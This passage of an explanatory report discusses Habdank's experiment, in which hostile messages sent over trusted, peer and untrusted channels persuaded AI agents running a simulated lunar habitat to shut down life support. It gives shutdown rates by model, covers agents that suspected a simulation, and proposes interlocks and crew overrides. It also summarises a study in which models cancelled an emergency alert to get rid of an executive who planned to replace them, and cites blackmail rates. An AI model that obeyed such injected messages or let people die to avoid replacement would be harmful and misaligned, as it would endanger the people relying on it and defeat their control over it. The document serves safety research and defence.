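| Grok 4.6 | Peer | 11 of 41 | 11 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | Untrusted | 0 of 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | Trusted | 6 of 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | Peer | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, original instructions | Trusted | 16 of 16 | 15 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6, three variants, extended instructions | Trusted | 16 of 17 | 1 | 0 |
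| GPT-6, three variants, extended instructions | Trusted | 1 of 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Trusted, peer or untrusted | 0 of 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mixed | 5 of 10 | 2 | 0 |

The whole crew died in 30 runs with the main hostile messages and in five with a variant that Habdank analyses separately. In another 12 runs, between one and three people died after a shutdown. Some of the deaths in those 12 runs may be due to chance, because BioSim gives every crew member a small random risk of death even in good air. One to three people died in 19 of 590 full-length runs without a shutdown, and in five of those 19 the first death came before any hostile message. At that rate, chance would explain two or three of the 12 runs. It can't plausibly explain the 35 runs in which the whole crew died, since that never happened without a shutdown.

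Even in runs without hostile messages, the simulated air also went outside NASA's limits for normal operation. Carbon dioxide reached 1.67% of the air and oxygen fell as low as 23.8%. At the habitat's nominal pressure of 55 kPa, those are about 7 mmHg of carbon dioxide and 13 kPa of oxygen. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the agents did than of how soon a real crew would die.

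### Which sources an agent obeys

The clearest result came from Grok 4.7, which shut down life support in all six runs on the trusted channel and in none of the six on the peer channel, although the messages were identical. If the channel's status had made no difference, a split this extreme would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 experiments.

AI companies want their models to give some sources more authority than others. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, assigns every instruction an authority level and tells its models to follow the higher-level instruction when two conflict. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says Claude works for Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and their users. Text that a model reads through a tool would normally count as information, with no authority of its own.

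Habdank's trusted channel was an exception because the operator had given it authority. The agent's instructions gave it the duty to keep the crew alive and also required it to treat the channel as the source of its assignment. They did not specify whether a message on the channel could change that duty. The agent therefore had two conflicting instructions of the same rank, and ranking the sources could not resolve the conflict. This makes the shutdowns easier to understand but no less worrying, because a real habitat would need a similar channel. A crew's daily plan comes from mission control, and an AI that ignored mission control would be of little use.

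Labeling the channel as having no authority did not fully protect the crew either. GPT-5.6 Luna, a variant of that model, shut down life support in 4 of 17 runs on the untrusted channel and in 10 of 20 on the peer channel.

Habdank concludes that people should decide, outside the model, which channels may change a life-critical duty, and that nothing a model reads from a data channel should be able to change a duty if breaking it would cause irreversible harm. That seems right. Adding a sentence to the agent's instructions might help, but the agent would still have to interpret it while reading a message containing arguments against it.

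### Agents that restored life support

In 45 of the 90 runs in which the main hostile messages led to a shutdown, the agent turned everything back on at least once. In 26 of those 45, it then shut something down again, and 16 of them ended with life support off. GPT-5.6 agents reversed a shutdown in 39 of 48 runs, compared with 1 of 36 for Grok agents. One Grok 4.7 agent kept the equipment off after reading that a crew member had died, and in its recorded reasoning it treated the death as an expected result.

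When GPT-5.6 agents restored life support, they often seem to have been responding to worsening air. If life support was off at the start of a watch, they restored it 20% of the time when carbon dioxide was in the upper two thirds of the readings observed, and 7% of the time when it was in the lowest third. The only GPT-6 agent that shut down life support restored it one watch later, when carbon dioxide had reached about 12 mmHg. It reported, "Given the board readings, I did not follow that instruction."

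A 20% chance per watch of reversing a shutdown is a poor safeguard. If the watches were independent, about a third of shutdowns would remain in place after 20 hours, and carbon dioxide could have risen by 15 mmHg by then. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 took longer than that, leaving both removers off for seven watches before restoring one because the crew could no longer work. If the wrong command had opened a vent to vacuum, the crew would have died long before the next watch.

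Recovery also varied within the GPT-5.6 family. GPT-5.6 Luna kept life support off to the end in 15 of 16 trusted runs with the original instructions. With the extended instructions, the three GPT-5.6 variants did so in 1 of 17. The messages and the mix of variants also changed between the two sets of runs, so the results don't show which change caused the difference.

### A harmless request for comparison

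Habdank also tested whether agents gave human life more weight than their other instructions. The extended instructions required the agent to read the channel twice in each watch and compare the results. The second reading always returned the same data, so skipping it had no physical effect. In some runs, the messages asked the agent only to skip this check, not to change life support. An agent that gave special protection to human life should have refused the lethal request more often than the harmless one.

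No model clearly prioritized the crew's lives. Habdank compared the two requests in 23 combinations of model and channel. In 12 of them, both requests always failed or both always succeeded, so the comparison can't show whether the model prioritized the crew. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, refused both, so it may have valued the crew's lives or may have refused to let a message change any duty. In the other 11 combinations, agents carried out the lethal request more often than the other request in six, equally often in two and less often in three.

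The most striking difference was in GPT-5.6 on the trusted channel, where life support was off at the end of at least one watch in 13 of 17 runs, while agents skipped the harmless check in only 5 of 17. A gap that large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time, but Habdank made roughly 100 comparisons, so one or two such gaps would be unsurprising. The two requests also differed in ways other than their consequences. An agent could check the harmless request against its own instructions, and Habdank had spent longer refining the lethal messages. Without the GPT-5.6 runs on the trusted channel, the two requests succeeded almost equally often, in 25 of 162 runs and 25 of 161.

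The comparison undermines the assumption that an agent will become harder to persuade as the stakes rise, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.6 valued a routine check above four lives.

### How much the models differ

The improvement from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 is too large to be chance. Given the number of runs, the true shutdown rate on the trusted channel could be anywhere from 73% to 99% for GPT-5.6 and from about 0.5% to 15% for GPT-6. Habdank allowed the newer model more tool calls in each watch, but the gap was just as clear in runs with the old limit, where the rate was 10 of 11 for GPT-5.6 and 1 of 11 for GPT-6.

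The improvement is harder to interpret. Habdank tested GPT-6 on the messages that had worked on GPT-5.6 with the extended instructions, without adapting them to the new model. A determined attacker would adapt them, and would also try the messages that had led GPT-5.6 Luna to keep life support off in 15 of 16 runs, which Habdank did not test on GPT-6.

Comparisons between companies are even weaker, because Habdank chose messages that had already succeeded and developed them mostly against Grok. Choosing messages this way is reasonable for a safety test, since an attacker would do the same, but the rates are for unusually effective messages and may make Grok look worse than its rivals. When Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna received the same messages, Luna was at least as likely as Grok to begin a shutdown on every channel.

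Claude Sonnet 5 received messages selected for their success against Grok, and messages selected for Claude might have worked better. It had no shutdowns in 13 runs, which is encouraging but consistent with a true shutdown rate of up to 23%. All six runs with the larger Claude Opus 5 failed the technical review. The experiment included no Google models, and it can't show how models released since then would behave.

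### The executive in the server room

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, had tested a different reason models might let someone die. Each model worked as an office assistant, and an executive planned to replace it with one that had different goals. The executive then became trapped in a server room with lethal oxygen and temperature levels. The model could cancel the alert to the emergency services, although its instructions allowed this only for false alarms.

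Most of the ten models in the results cancelled the alert in more than half of 100 trials. The rate was 94% for DeepSeek-R1, 65% for Claude Opus 4, 54% for GPT-4.1, 7% for GPT-4.5 and zero for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic left the models few other ways to reach their goals and called the scenario "extremely contrived". All ten are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

Nobody ordered the model to let the executive die. It had its own goal and a reason to get rid of the executive, so it is closer to a controller with the wrong objective than to Habdank's agents, which accepted someone else's argument. Restricting who may give orders would therefore not have helped the executive, but an alert that the model could not cancel would have.

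Explicit safety instructions were not enough in either study. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to jeopardise human safety or exploit people's private affairs, its blackmail rate in a related scenario fell from 96% to 37%.

Nobody seems to have published a 2026 result for the lethal scenario. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld its results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model's output often included remarks that it was being tested, according to a company report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) turned to other failures, such as sabotaging code and helping with fraud. They caution that a low failure rate may only mean that researchers did not find the version of a scenario that would have produced the failure in that model. The same caution applies to the results for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6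 in the lunar habitat.

Training has improved behaviour in related scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports how often Claude Sonnet 4 resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in tests. Training on examples of an assistant behaving well cut the average rate from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. None of the three tests involved a persuasive message, so it remains an open question whether such training would keep an agent from being persuaded to endanger a crew's air.

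### Agents that suspected a simulation

An agent that believes the crew isn't real may have no reason to protect it. Habdank removed several clues that had revealed the simulation, such as placeholder names for the crew and a clock that didn't advance during a watch. In one early run, which Habdank excluded, an agent found the files that labelled the messages as a test.

The agents then almost stopped mentioning a simulation in their reports, but they still mentioned it in their recorded reasoning. Grok 4.7 used words such as "simulation" before the first hostile message in 54 of 72 runs, compared with 11 of 140 for Grok 4.6. The count is crude, because an agent might use the word while thinking about a model of the plant. No recorded reasoning exists for GPT-5.6 or the Claude models, so nobody can tell whether GPT-6 did better partly because it recognised a test more often.

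Suspicion did not reliably make Grok 4.7 safer or more dangerous. The model used words expressing suspicion in five of the six trusted runs, all of which ended with life support off, and in five of the six peer runs, none of which had a shutdown.

Studies of Claude give mixed evidence on whether it behaves worse when it takes a situation to be real or simulated. In the 2025 blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the trials where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. In a more recent Anthropic simulation of an earlier cybersecurity incident, two newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

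The second pattern is more dangerous for a habitat than the familiar problem of an agent that behaves well only when it thinks people are watching. An agent that treats harm as acceptable in a simulation could kill a real crew by mistaking their cabin for a simulated one. Developers would almost certainly train and test a life support agent in simulators, so its first readings from a real habitat would look much like those it had seen in tests.

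### Claims that an agent cannot disprove

Habdank proposes that an agent should not give up its duty to protect people just because it can't disprove a reason for doing so, and that anyone who claims the people don't matter should have to prove it.

One possible mistake is far worse than the other, which supports this proposal just as it justified sheltering the space station's crew on weak evidence of an ammonia leak. Obeying a correct message saves a few kilowatts of power and some wear on the machines, while obeying a false one kills four people. If the loss is a million times the benefit, the agent would have to be more than 99.9999% sure that nobody needs the air before it obeyed, and no text message could justify that much confidence. The same reasoning applies when the agent suspects it is in a simulation, since running life support for imaginary people wastes almost nothing.

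The proposal works less well when both choices put people at risk. During an ammonia leak, for example, an agent that demanded proof before stopping the fans could kill the crew. The agent's duty should therefore be to protect people, rather than to keep any particular machine running. The agent also shouldn't overrule the crew on routine work. An astronaut repairing a scrubber has to be able to cut its power, even if the agent can't verify the reason.

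Habdank also suggests that agents check claims about their situation against their instruments. If agents are told that a compartment is empty, rising carbon dioxide there would be evidence that someone is still breathing in it. Some of the agents that restored life support used such readings, but only after shutting it down. Instruments can't settle whether the whole habitat is a simulation, so only the burden of proof helps with that question.

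No one has properly tested either idea. In the recorded reasoning Habdank read, agents that refused usually mentioned the crew, while agents that complied mentioned their assignment. But a model's stated reasons may not have caused its behaviour. Habdank proposes varying how strongly the instruments contradict a message and measuring whether agents check the instruments before acting.

Another question is whether the duty should be a fixed rule. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly relies on good judgement rather than rules but lists a few things that Claude should never do, and OpenAI also has rules that neither users nor developers can override. Never stopping all carbon dioxide removal in an occupied cabin because of a message would be a good candidate for such a rule. The hostile messages worked on the agents' judgement, and the rare emergencies that call for an exception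 would show up on the instruments or be reported by the crew.

### No override and no interlock

The simulated crew followed a fixed schedule. They could not leave, turn a machine back on or tell the agent that they were still alive, and no interlock rejected a command to cut the power to zero. A real spacecraft designed this way would not meet NASA's rules on crew override and hazardous software. The experiment therefore tested a language model with nothing to stop it, which is useful for studying the model but exaggerates the danger to a well-designed habitat. Habdank did not test a crew override or an interlock, so their effects can only be inferred.

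An interlock like the one described earlier for the space station would probably have prevented most of the 35 cases in which the whole crew died. A small conventional program would check the agent's requests and could block any that would switch off the last working carbon dioxide remover or the oxygen supply while anyone was aboard.

However, protecting only those three machines would leave gaps. After receiving hostile messages, one Grok 4.6 agent left all three running but switched off the ventilation between compartments, and carbon dioxide reached 6.6% of the air, or about 27 mmHg. A GPT-5.6 agent switched off the oxygen pressure control instead. A better interlock would also monitor the air with its own sensors and restart any equipment needed when a reading reached its limit.

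A crew override would probably have saved many of the crews too. Carbon dioxide took about 15 hours to reach the emergency level, so even a sleeping crew would have had time to respond to an alarm and switch the machines back on by hand, provided the alarm reached them without passing through the agent.

Restoring the power once might not be enough. The agent would return four hours later and read the same messages, and more than half of the agents that restored life support on their own later shut it down again. An override should therefore lock the agent out of the equipment until a person gives control back.
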